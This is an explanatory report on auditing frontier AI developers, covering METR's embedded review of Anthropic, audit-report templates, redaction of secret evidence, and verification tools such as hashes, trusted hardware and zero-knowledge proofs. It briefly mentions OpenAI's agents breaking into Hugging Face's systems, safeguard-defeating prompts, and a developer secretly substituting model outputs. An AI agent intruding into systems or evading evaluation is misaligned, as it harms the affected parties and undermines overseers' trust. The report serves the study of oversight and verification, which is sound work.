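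METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost it a great deal. Gyges also traces an indirect link to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there and is married to Anthropic's president. It funded the organisation from which METR split off, as well as a programme at the research institute RAND that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR but admits to having no proof.

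**Staff.** Gyges puts METR's total staff at about 35, against thousands at Anthropic.

**Revocable access.** Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave. A bank cannot do that to its examiners.

In its published policies, METR calls accurate and impartial assessments its highest priority and commits to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. It relies on donations and a small contract with the EU's AI Office, and it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. That rule does not address Gyges's complaint about Coefficient Giving, which concerns investors. METR also acknowledges using "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering.

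The tokens are a smaller problem than a fee would be, because METR does not rely on them for income, but they matter if its research would slow down without them. Donors could remove the problem by paying for the tokens at the normal price. Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. METR could do this without waiting for a law or a new inspectorate, and the review would be more informative than either side's assurances.

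The objection about staff is somewhat weaker now than when Gyges wrote. The six people with employee-like access are about a quarter of the 25 technical staff listed on METR's website, which is a serious commitment. They cannot watch thousands of employees, but PCAOB inspectors do not read every audit either. A small team can draw sound conclusions from a sample if it chooses the sample itself, though it is less able to guarantee that nothing went wrong outside that sample. METR also now has to divide its people between Anthropic and OpenAI.

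METR's record is mixed evidence on whether social ties soften its reviews. It has published several criticisms that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to avoid, which a captive reviewer would be unlikely to do. But it has also agreed every time that the risk was low, which could be because the risk was in fact low or because METR is too friendly to say otherwise. The test will be a case where METR thinks a model is too dangerous to release and Anthropic disagrees.

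Revocable access would matter most in that case. Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports, but it can end the arrangement after an unwelcome one, and METR's staff know this. Anthropic would lose public trust by expelling them, which gives METR some protection while the public is watching. A legal right of access would also protect METR at other times.

Anthropic responds to the broader charge by saying that embedded evaluators make its responsibility for safety easier to verify and do not replace it, and it still compares them to bank examiners. It aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If the proposal funds evaluators from a public pool but still lets each company choose its evaluator and end the work, it will adopt only one part of the package that worked in Gujarat, and nobody has shown that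 this part works alone.

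## What should a portable audit report contain?

Even an independent, well-paid auditor can write a report that nobody else can use. Suppose an employer is considering software that screens résumés, and the vendor sends its internal audit report. The employer did not commission the audit and may never speak to the auditors, so it has to judge the software mainly from the report. A portable audit report is one that a reader in this position can understand, compare, check and rely on for a stated purpose.

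Four tests follow from this definition. A stranger to the project should be able to:

- tell exactly what the auditors examined
- compare the report with reports on other systems
- check the reasoning behind the conclusion
- see which decisions the report supports.

A portable report can still reach the wrong conclusion, but a careful reader should be able to discover the mistake. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach in its reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. A developer can meet the standard while describing a badly flawed test, as long as outsiders have enough information to recognise the flaws.

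### What did the auditors examine?

The report should give the exact system and version, including any settings that affect its decisions. A vendor may release a dozen versions a year, and each employer may choose a different cut-off score. If the auditors write only "our screening model", an employer could rely on a test of a different system from the one it is buying. For full credit under STREAM, a developer that tested only an earlier version of a model must estimate how much that version's abilities differ from those of the released one.

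The report should also state the system's intended use. A screener that works well for warehouse jobs may be poor at choosing nurses, and a hospital has no reason to suspect this if the auditors don't say the screener was meant for warehouse jobs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (ten governments, counting the EU), recommends that evaluators define precisely what they are measuring and acknowledge what they leave out. For example, an evaluator who scores "communication skills" should explain whether that means clear writing or only correct spelling.

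### Can the reader compare it with other reports?

To compare audit reports, readers need to know the pass criteria and who chose them. One vendor might pass its screener at an impact ratio of 0.8 and another at 0.6, and both could truthfully announce a pass. A vendor that sets the pass mark after seeing the result can always pass, so under STREAM, developers state whether they set their thresholds before the test and what results would have changed their conclusion.

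Methods and settings can affect a score as much as the system does. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives the example of a test in which AI models troubleshoot virology experiments. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the older o1, both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer per question. When the test's designers later required the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used. Without that disclosure, a reader could easily mistake o3's 59% and 44% for the scores of two different models. The easier format also didn't show that o3 was better than o1.

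Evaluators often change their methods as they go, for instance by rewording a prompt because the model keeps refusing to answer. The network advises evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the evaluators fixed a faulty test or kept adjusting it until they liked the results.

The report should also explain where the data came from, how the auditors sampled it, and how many cases they left out and why. Without this, readers can't tell whether a sample is representative or flattering. Under STREAM, developers must report how many questions they used. For full credit, they must also report how many questions the complete test contains and how they chose the subset.

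A report should give an uncertainty range for each result. If one screener has an impact ratio of 0.84 and another has 0.80, each based on a few hundred applicants, the difference may be due to chance. An employer that sees only the two figures might pay more for the first screener and get no benefit.

Published results seldom include all this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results on 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold about half the time. When settings are missing,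 readers will find it hard to tell whether somebody made a mistake or the organisations ran different tests.

Part of their remedy is to trace each score to exactly what it measures. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" becomes a statement about the model's accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, one of a family of mathematics tests.

### Can the reader check the reasoning?

The report should state who the auditors are, who paid them and what other ties they have to the company. Otherwise, a vendor can present its own staff's work as an outsider's. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, from the AI auditing firm BABL AI, describes ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard that separates roles including the party responsible for the system, whoever measures it, whoever commissions the audit and the practitioner who gives the conclusion. One company can fill more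 than one role, so listing who filled each would let readers quickly see how independent the audit was.

The report should list the access the auditors had and any access the company refused. "We found no problems" means little if the auditors could not look where problems were most likely. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list everything they excluded and give the reason, such as a lack of resources or a denial of access. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a rating scheme in which the lowest of four grades means the auditor had inadequate access, so a company can't improve its grade by withholding its records.

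Each claim should cite its evidence. *ESAA-Security* (2026) describes a system for auditing the security of AI-generated code. Every finding includes the check number, the severity, the relevant code or configuration, an explanation and a suggested repair. The system writes the report last, from these records. A team that writes its conclusions first and adds references later is more likely to make unsupported claims.

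*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), in which an AI system audits policy documents, warns that a report can describe a document correctly but cite invalid evidence from other sources. The paper's report format keeps the document, the other evidence and the auditor's claims separate, so a checker can examine each of them.

The report should grade its findings, as METR does with minor, significant and critical, because a reader with 40 ungraded findings may miss the most serious one. It should also include disagreements among the auditors and the auditee's response. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in a draft, but would keep the companies' responses on record and publish them where appropriate. If the report omits a dispute, readers will assume everyone agreed and may accept a point that an expert on the team thought was wrong.

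### What decisions does it support?

A portable audit report should state its assurance level so that readers know how much confidence to place in its conclusions. Otherwise, an auditor who read some documents for two weeks and one who tested a system for a year could write the same favourable sentence. The report should also state its limits. For example, an employer might assume that an "audited" hiring screener picks good employees, but equal selection rates don't show that.

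A redaction statement says what was withheld, at whose request, and whether the conclusions depend on it. Without one, readers can't tell whether a missing paragraph contained a customer's name or a failed test. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a company publishes only a summary, the auditor should attest that the summary is fair.

Validity conditions are the facts that must stay true for the conclusion to hold, such as the model version, the cut-off score and the type of job. If the report doesn't list them, the vendor can keep showing the report to customers long after replacing the model.

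Finally, a named person should sign the report and take responsibility for it. If nobody does, everyone involved can later blame someone else for a false statement. Brundage and colleagues cite research on financial auditing in which results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings.

### Four existing templates

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit reports on frontier developers have six parts: scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning, recommendations and documentation. The reasoning for each conclusion should be detailed enough that another auditor with the same access could repeat the key steps and reach a similar result.

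*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist designed after a review of 25 papers on evaluation. Auditors using it must justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout. They must also report on six topics: who they are, what they evaluated, how they did it, their access and resources, the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Integrity covers how the company selected and paid the auditors, conflicts of interest, and contractual limits on what the auditors may disclose.

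STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. It covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, but in much more detail than the other templates do. For example, if an AI model grades the answers, the developer must name that model, describe its instructions and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts.

A SOC 2 security report begins with a management assertion, a written statement by the company's managers that their description of the system is accurate and their controls are well designed. In a Type 2 report, they also state that the controls worked throughout a certain period, such as January to June. The auditor tests the controls and gives an opinion on these claims.

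Suppose the company says it closes the accounts of departing employees within a day. The auditor checks 25 former employees and finds that two could still log in a week after leaving. The report lists the control, the test and the result, and the two failures count as an exception. According to Strike Graph's *Demystifying the SOC 2 report*, some reports also include a section for management's response to exceptions. The auditor can still give a favourable overall opinion, but the customer will see the two failures and can decide how much they matter.

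AI developers could borrow the management assertion. METR had to pick out the main claims in Anthropic's risk reports before it could rate them, whereas a signed list of claims would give every reviewer the same starting point. But a company could leave out any claim it expected to fail, so auditors should be free to add their own. This fits Brundage and colleagues' view that auditors should not just validate methods the company has selected.

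The table compares the four templates. "Partly" means that a template covers some of the field. "Elsewhere" means that Brundage and colleagues recommend the field outside their six-part list.

| Field | Brundage and colleagues | Audit Cards | STREAM | SOC 2 (Type 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and version | No | Yes | Yes | Partly: system and period |
| Intended use | No | Yes | Partly: the feared misuse | Partly: the service provided |
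| Criteria and who chose them | Elsewhere | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Auditor, payer and conflicts | Elsewhere | Yes | Partly: graders and test designers | Partly: auditor only |
| Access granted and refused | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Data, exclusions and sampling | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Methods and settings | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Results with uncertainty | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly: results only |
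| Claims linked to evidence | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Graded findings | No | No | No | Partly: the overall opinion |
| Disagreements and auditee's response | Elsewhere | Partly | Partly: disagreements | Yes, if management responds |
| Assurance level | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Redaction statement | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Validity conditions | Elsewhere | Yes | Partly: forecasts | Partly: dates |
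| Sign-off | Elsewhere | No | No | Yes |

Many of the gaps reflect each template's purpose. STREAM has no field for refused access because developers use it to report their own tests. SOC 2 reports normally go only to customers and others who agree to keep them confidential, so they need less redaction. But an employer that received any of these reports about a résumé screener would still have to ask for missing information. None of the four requires auditors to grade each finding by severity, although METR has shown that AI reviewers can do it. The EU's template for audits of online platforms covers several of the weaker rows, including conflicts of interest and sampling.

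### Which fields are contested?

All four templates cover limitations and, in some form, methods and evidence. Existing reports already tend to cover these topics. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published from 2023 to early 2025. Each topic received 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for comprehensive coverage. Limitations averaged 1.30, scope 1.25 and methods 1.15, but access and resources averaged only 0.35 and integrity 0.15. None of the reports explained what changes would make it obsolete.

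Official guidance had similar gaps. Of 21 regulations, standards and company policies, only two called for reports to disclose the auditors' access and resources, and eight called for disclosures about integrity. The scores are coarse, and some of the documents have since changed. METR's recent reviews of Anthropic describe both METR's access and the company's power to make redactions. Still, the pattern makes sense, because disclosing the terms a developer gave its auditors may embarrass it in a way that describing its methods would not.

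People also disagree about how much to reveal about the auditors. The Audit Cards checklist covers their expertise and cultural background, but lets them report this anonymously and as a group to protect their privacy. Signing the report would identify them. It would be enough for the lead auditor to sign and for the rest of the team to be described as a group, as long as the report disclosed everyone's financial ties to the company.

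Some details of an audit could help criminals, or let a developer train its next model on the test. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends sharing enough for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. UK AISI summarises this as a case for maximum transparency that still allows evaluators to withhold things like biological-weapons datasets and tricks for getting round a model's safeguards.

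Developers have withheld more than they need to. Reed and colleagues examined three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that none included an example question from its chemical and biological benchmarks or full details of how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. They suggest publishing one question with the dangerous parts removed, and showing the full methods to an outsider who can vouch for them. One question out of hundreds would barely help a developer train for the test, but it would give readers a much better idea of how hard the test is.

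None of the three reports specified what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Some developers prefer to weigh all their evidence together, which makes it hard to write a rule in advance. Reed and colleagues reply that a developer could publish an indicative list of worrying results and still change its interpretation later. This would be a small burden, since a developer that departs from its list would only have to explain why, and readers could judge the explanation.

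Another open question is whether a report should give one overall rating. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, a system's overall rating is the lowest rating it receives at any stage of its development and use. This stops a company from offsetting a dangerous weakness with high ratings elsewhere. But a system with one weak stage gets the same overall rating as a system that is weak at every stage, so readers also need the rating for each stage, which the scheme provides.

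### Do templates encourage box-ticking?

A company can fill in every field without telling the reader anything useful. Under "limitations", for instance, it could write that all tests have limitations. Brundage and colleagues connect this problem with Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, people pursue the measure instead of what it was supposed to represent. They also warn of the opposite danger, that if standards are too flexible, companies can shop around for a favourable auditor and auditors can cut corners.

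Templates also take time to complete. Reuel and colleagues argue that evaluators have mostly not adopted checklists, which make them copy the same information into several forms. They therefore designed Evaluation Cards to draw on existing sources automatically and to be useful even when many fields are empty. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that a long checklist could take up time that small organisations need for the audit itself.

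In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues tried to make box-ticking harder by replacing vague prompts with specific questions. A developer can answer "Does it describe how the test was developed?" with almost any sentence, but it is harder to be vague about whether somebody independently reviewed the answer key. They had five people score two reports using a draft of STREAM, then clarified the criteria. Even so, Reed and colleagues found that scoring unavoidably required some judgment, so two people scored most of the evaluations separately before all three authors settled the differences.

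A template can also accept an omission if the report explains it, so that auditors don't have to do pointless work just to complete the template. STREAM gives full credit to a developer that explains why it did not compare the model with human experts. Under Staufer and colleagues' scoring rule, a report would get full marks on review if it said that nobody had reviewed it and explained why.

A template can standardize a report's contents without standardizing its layout or the audit method. AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023) notes that the rules for describing a system specify what a company must disclose but leave the format open. An AI audit template could do the same and let auditors choose their tests, provided they disclose which ones they chose.

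Optional fields suit a public database like Evaluation Cards, which has to work with whatever people have published. They work less well in a report that someone will rely on, because the author can skip the awkward ones. Data from Reuel and colleagues show how little people publish when they don't have to. The median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the fields. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers had filled in none.

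It would therefore be better to make all sixteen fields compulsory but let auditors answer each in a sentence, including "we did not check this". Most answers would take minutes to write, because a competent audit team already knows them. It is still uncertain how much readers would gain. Staufer, McCaslin and their colleagues examined what reports contain but did not test whether people who read fuller reports catch more errors.

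### An invented specimen

In this invented example, a vendor's internal team audits its résumé screener and publishes a short report:

> We tested our résumé screener for bias on 1,800 job applicants. It advanced 40% of applicants in group A and 33% in group B. The impact ratio is 0.825, above the four-fifths line, so the screener passed.

The screener advanced 400 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 264 of 800 in group B, so the team correctly calculated the ratio of selection rates as 0.33 / 0.40 = 0.825. But before doing the calculation, the team had dropped 200 incomplete records, all from group B.

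Here is a report on the same audit with all sixteen fields. The team makes the same choice and reaches the same conclusion.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Résumé screener 4.2, with a cut-off score of 70 |
| Intended use | Choosing warehouse applicants for a first interview |
| Criteria | Impact ratio of at least 0.8; our compliance manager chose this before the test |
| Auditor, payer and conflicts | Three employees of the vendor, which paid for the audit; one helped build version 3 |
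| Access | All code and scores, and records from three employers; a fourth employer refused |
| Data and exclusions | All 2,000 applicants from January to June 2026. We dropped 200 incomplete records, all from group B. The screener had advanced 36 of these applicants |
| Method | Share of group B advanced, divided by share of group A advanced |
| Results | Group A: 400 of 1,000. Group B: 264 of 800. Ratio: 0.825 (95% interval: 0.73 to 0.93) |
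| Evidence | Counts: applicant log, file 3. Ratio: calculation sheet, file 5 |
| Findings | Minor: incomplete records came only from group B |
| Disagreements and response | One auditor wanted to keep the 200 records. The product team replied that incomplete records make scores unreliable |
| Assurance level | Limited: nobody outside the company has checked the log |
| Limits | We did not test for bias by age or disability, or whether the screener picks good workers |
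| Redactions | Employers' names, at their request; no conclusion depends on them |
| Validity conditions | The version, cut-off score and type of job stay the same |
| Sign-off | J. Moreau, head of internal audit, 14 September 2026 |

The employer can now put the missing applicants back. The screener advanced 264 + 36 = 300 of the 1,000 applicants in group B, or 30%. The impact ratio is

0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

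This is below the four-fifths line, so the screener failed the team's own test.

The team may not have meant to deceive anyone, since analysts often remove incomplete records. But the screener had made a decision about each of these 200 people, and it advanced only 18% of them, compared with 33% of the others in group B. It may give low scores to résumés with gaps. If so, the team removed the applicants the screener treated worst. The employer should also ask whether group A had no incomplete records or whether the team looked for them only in group B.

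The range of uncertainty is another warning. With these counts, a standard approximation is to multiply and divide the ratio by

e^(1.96 × √(1/400 − 1/1,000 + 1/264 − 1/800)) ≈ 1.13

This gives an interval of 0.73 to 0.93. Even before restoring the dropped records, the employer can see that the screener's long-run ratio could be below 0.8. With all 2,000 applicants, the interval is 0.66 to 0.85. The long-run ratio could still be above 0.8, but the vendor has no basis for announcing a pass.

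A less complete report could also have led the employer to the problem. Suppose the team had disclosed the 200 dropped records but not how many of those applicants the screener had advanced. To reach a ratio of 0.8, the screener would have had to advance 320 of the 1,000 applicants in group B, 56 more than the 264 already counted. The employer could then have asked the vendor whether at least 56 of the 200 advanced. Only 36 did, so the ratio was below 0.8.

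STREAM was not designed for hiring tools, but if the team had applied it, its criterion on how many items the evaluators used and how they chose them would have revealed the 200 dropped records. The criterion would not have required the figure of 36. Under Audit Cards, the team could have written only that "some records were incomplete". A SOC 2 auditor might have confirmed that the company runs a bias test every year, as its policy requires, without recalculating the ratio.

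A dishonest team could still write "exclusions: none". But J. Moreau would then have signed a false statement, and anyone who later obtained the applicant log could show it was false by counting the records.

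## How can a reader check a report when the evidence is secret?

The employer in the last example caught the vendor's mistake because the report gave the counts. If the vendor had kept the counts confidential, the employer would have seen only a ratio and the word "passed".

Companies often have good reasons to withhold evidence. It may contain trade secrets, such as how a developer trains its models, or personal data, such as the names of employees who spoke to the auditors. It may also contain dangerous information, such as the prompts that got a model to explain how to make a weapon. But these details are often the ones that would convince an outsider.

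In October 2026 Anthropic said that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because of the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. Instead, it shows the evidence to outside evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. The public then has to decide how far to trust the evaluators.

### What Anthropic redacted in November 2026

In METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

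METR used that right in the opening paragraph, telling readers that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the secret, but METR said the table and the notes in its text covered every redaction important to its conclusions.

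Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

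The reason for the redactions is plausible, because evidence about what makes research faster could help a rival do the same. But a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason, and readers could not tell the difference. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. One honest witness might have been enough to confirm a simple count, but another expert could reasonably interpret this evidence differently from METR, and outside experts cannot see it to check.

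Redaction notes cover only what the reviewer saw. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests for information, so readers need to know about refusals as well as redactions.

A report can also rest on secret evidence without containing any redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. For the earlier pilot report on sabotage, METR (2025) did review the redactions, and found them justified on balance and accurately marked. That finding is useful to readers because METR knew what had been redacted.

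### The case for open evidence

In September, Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but could form their own views on the difficult scientific questions. Cotra also expects publication to let companies learn each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which they can rarely do through private channels. Scientists with no stake in faster AI development could join the debate about standards, and readers could tell competent evaluators from lenient ones.

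The first benefit conflicts most directly with Anthropic's reason for redacting, since both concern what rivals would learn. How much they conflict depends on the subject. A company could explain how it monitors its AI agents without helping a competitor train a stronger model, but it would find it much harder to share evidence about why its research has accelerated without giving that help.

Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time make complete openness impossible. When METR investigated the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

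Readers can't fill the gaps by asking METR's staff, either. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and tells employees not to comment on AI developers based on non-public information. Its policy also warns against confirming that METR lacks access to something, because people could work out by elimination what it does have. This caution gives developers more reason to share secrets with METR, but it leaves readers with only the published text.

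### One report in several versions

A company can write one full report and prepare different versions for the public, the regulator and its own board. Anthropic's August risk report had a public version and a private one that METR read. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers send a full Model Report to the AI Office and publish at most a summary.

What each reader should get depends on why the material is secret:

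| Secret | Public version | Regulator's version | Board's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training method | That it exists, and which conclusions depend on it | In full | In full |
| An employee's complaint about a manager | The complaint in general terms | In full, if needed for an investigation | The details, without the employee's name |
| A prompt that defeats a safeguard | How often such prompts worked | In full, in secure storage | How often they worked and how serious the results were |

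The board shouldn't get the name, because the board could pass it to the manager. It doesn't need the prompt, since it can order a repair without knowing how to cause the failure.

Several versions can easily drift apart. To prevent this, the company should make each one by cutting the full text, never by rewriting it, and every redaction should have a number that stays the same in all versions. A regulator and a journalist can then discuss "redaction 7" without confusion. In an invented public report, the gap might read:

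> [Redaction 7: about 120 words, removed at the company's request as a trade secret. Conclusion 2 depends on it. The auditor believes that half of it could safely be public.]

The first sentence of the note gives the reason for the cut, the second is a statement of dependence, and in the third the auditor uses its right to disclose disagreement. Without that right, the auditor would appear to agree with every cut. A statement of dependence also matters when the cut text qualifies a sentence that remains. For example, Anthropic told the public that AI had "not yet" doubled its research speed, but its private report added that AI might have done so. A note that the cut text made the claim less certain would have warned readers without revealing the estimate.

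An auditor could also measure the dependence by stating a conclusion twice, with and without the secret evidence. Suppose the public evidence makes the auditor 60% confident that a safeguard works, and all the evidence together makes it 90%. The odds have risen from 1.5 to 9, so the secret evidence multiplied them by

(0.90 / 0.10) / (0.60 / 0.40) = 6

A sceptical reader who put the chance at 20% on the public evidence can apply the same factor, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.5, or a 60% chance. If a second expert thought the secret evidence deserved a factor of only 2, the sceptic would end at 33%. The reader still has to trust the auditor, but can see from the calculation how much the result depends on that trust.

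### Redactions compared with vetoes

Readers can see where a company has redacted a review, but if the company vetoes the whole review, they may never learn that it was written. Suppose evaluators finish ten reviews, three of them critical, and companies veto two of the critical ones. The public sees eight reviews, one of them critical, so the share of critical reviews appears to be 12.5% instead of 30%. Even an unused veto power can do harm if reviewers soften their criticism to avoid a veto.

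When a company has the right to edit a report, it is hard for outsiders to judge how that right affected the text. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, and METR signed off on the final text. METR could presumably have refused to sign off, but readers cannot tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

The best argument for a veto is that a nervous company might not let reviewers in without one. A veto may be acceptable in a first pilot, where the alternative is no review at all, but it is a poor basis for a report that customers or regulators will rely on.

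An unlimited right to redact can come close to a veto, because the company could delete nearly everything in the report. The arrangement for METR's embedded team is better, because Anthropic can redact only predefined categories of information and has no veto. It would be better still if someone other than Anthropic settled disputes about what belongs in a category. A deadline would also help, so that the company can't delay a review until it is no longer useful.

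### Hashes, signatures and machine-readable results

Some tools let readers confirm facts about a file they are not allowed to see. One is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters whether the file is a one-page letter or an entire model. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

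An auditor can print the hash of the full report in the public version. A court that obtains the full report three years later can hash its copy and compare the result with the printed hash to see whether anyone has altered the report. A hash of the model's weights identifies which version the auditor tested.

Hashing alone may not protect a short secret. Suppose the company withholds a speed-up between 1.00 and 3.00, given to two decimal places. There are only 201 possibilities, so a rival could hash them all and find the match. To prevent this, the auditor adds a long random string to the number before hashing it, and keeps the string secret until the company releases the number. If each redaction has its own hash of this kind, the company can later release redaction 7 and prove that the text is the original, while keeping redaction 8 secret.

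A digital signature shows who vouched for a file. The auditor keeps one key private and publishes a matching one. Software combines the private key with the report's hash to make the signature, and anyone can check it with the public key. If a vendor edits the report after the auditor signs it, the check fails. A signature doesn't prove the date, because the signer can set a computer's clock to any day. To help establish the date, the auditor can also enter the hash in a public log that nobody can rewrite.

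Both tools work on any file, including a scanned document that software cannot easily read. OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, is a format from the US standards agency NIST that makes a report's contents readable to software. In an OSCAL results file, each observation has an identifier, a method (examine, interview or test) and links to evidence, which can include hashes. Each finding lists the observations behind it and marks a requirement as satisfied or not satisfied. A buyer with reports from 30 vendors could use a program to list every unsatisfied requirement, or every finding that cites no observation.

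NIST designed OSCAL for security controls, such as closing the accounts of departing employees, so AI auditors would need to agree on how to record things like uncertainty ranges and model versions. A program can confirm that a finding cites file 3, but not that file 3 supports the finding.

### Test runs inside trusted hardware

A hash cannot show that a score came from the model in question. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, address this with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner should be unable to read. Their procedure lets a developer and an auditor work together without showing each other their secrets:

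1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. The sealed environment starts from a published software image and creates a fresh pair of keys. The hardware signs a statement of what is running, called an attestation, which the developer and the auditor both check.
3. The developer uploads the model and the auditor uploads the test, both encrypted so that only the environment can read them.
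4. The environment runs the test and releases one overall result. It also publishes an attestation, in a public log, that links the result to hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
5. A user can later talk to the model inside another such environment, which first checks the model's hash against the log. Each reply comes with an attestation linking it to the audited model and its score.

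Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and ran 500 prompts on each of three benchmarks. The environment had no GPU, so it produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. At those speeds, a test that needs a million tokens would take more than six days in the prototype and under an hour and a half on the GPU.

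By the paper's prices, the sealed version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU $0.12, a ratio of about 48. The paper's introduction gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside the sealed environment. Schnabl and colleagues expect sealed GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps 5 times.

They also had to compress the model to make it fit. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% in a GPU run that also allowed longer inputs. The procedure can prove that the compressed model came from the uncompressed one, but not that the two behave alike.

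Everyone involved must trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found attacks on such systems. Running the test on several makers' hardware lets each reader choose which attestation to believe. But it also gives thieves more targets, since breaking into any one environment would expose the model and the questions.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows a checker that somebody did a calculation correctly. The checker doesn't have to see the secret numbers in the calculation or trust any hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that applies this to language models. It lets a provider commit to one model and then prove that each response came from that model.

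*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes two phases. In the offline phase, the provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of one exact set of weights. This phase takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. In the online phase, the provider produces a proof for each request, and the user's computer checks it against the commitment.

Proofs of this type rely on random checks. The prover writes out the model's arithmetic as a long list of numbers that must satisfy certain equations, then encodes the list so that one false step spoils a large share of the entries. The prover uses hashes to lock the list before any entries are selected for checking. If a false calculation spoils half the entries, the chance that 40 random checks all miss it is 0.5^40, or less than one in a trillion. The prover also mixes in random numbers so that the selected entries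 reveal nothing about the weights.

Anthropic's team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one high-end GPU can generate proofs for about 110 tokens per second. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds.

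A benchmark of 1,000 such requests would take about 2.6 hours to prove and nearly five hours to check, and the proofs would take up 19 gigabytes. An auditor could manage this for a short test. But 1,024 tokens is also the maximum for a request, so FlashProve cannot yet cover the long tasks that matter most in judging whether an AI agent could do research by itself. Methods that need less computation may follow. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) proposes verifying a computation with techniques that keep it private.

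FlashProve's software could also contain mistakes. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound, but Pogorelec notes that they don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

The most practical use for auditors may be to show which model is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that participants discussed this at length because it would let a user learn whether a company had changed the model since its evaluation. Readers could then check one of a report's validity conditions themselves. It would also expose the trick in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, where a developer secretly returned the model's answer to a different input.

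| Tool | What a reader can confirm | What the reader must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Nobody has changed the file | The hash function | Almost nothing |
| Digital signature | The holder of a key signed this file | That the key is the auditor's and nobody stole it | Almost nothing |
| OSCAL file | Which findings cite which evidence | Whoever entered the data | Staff time |
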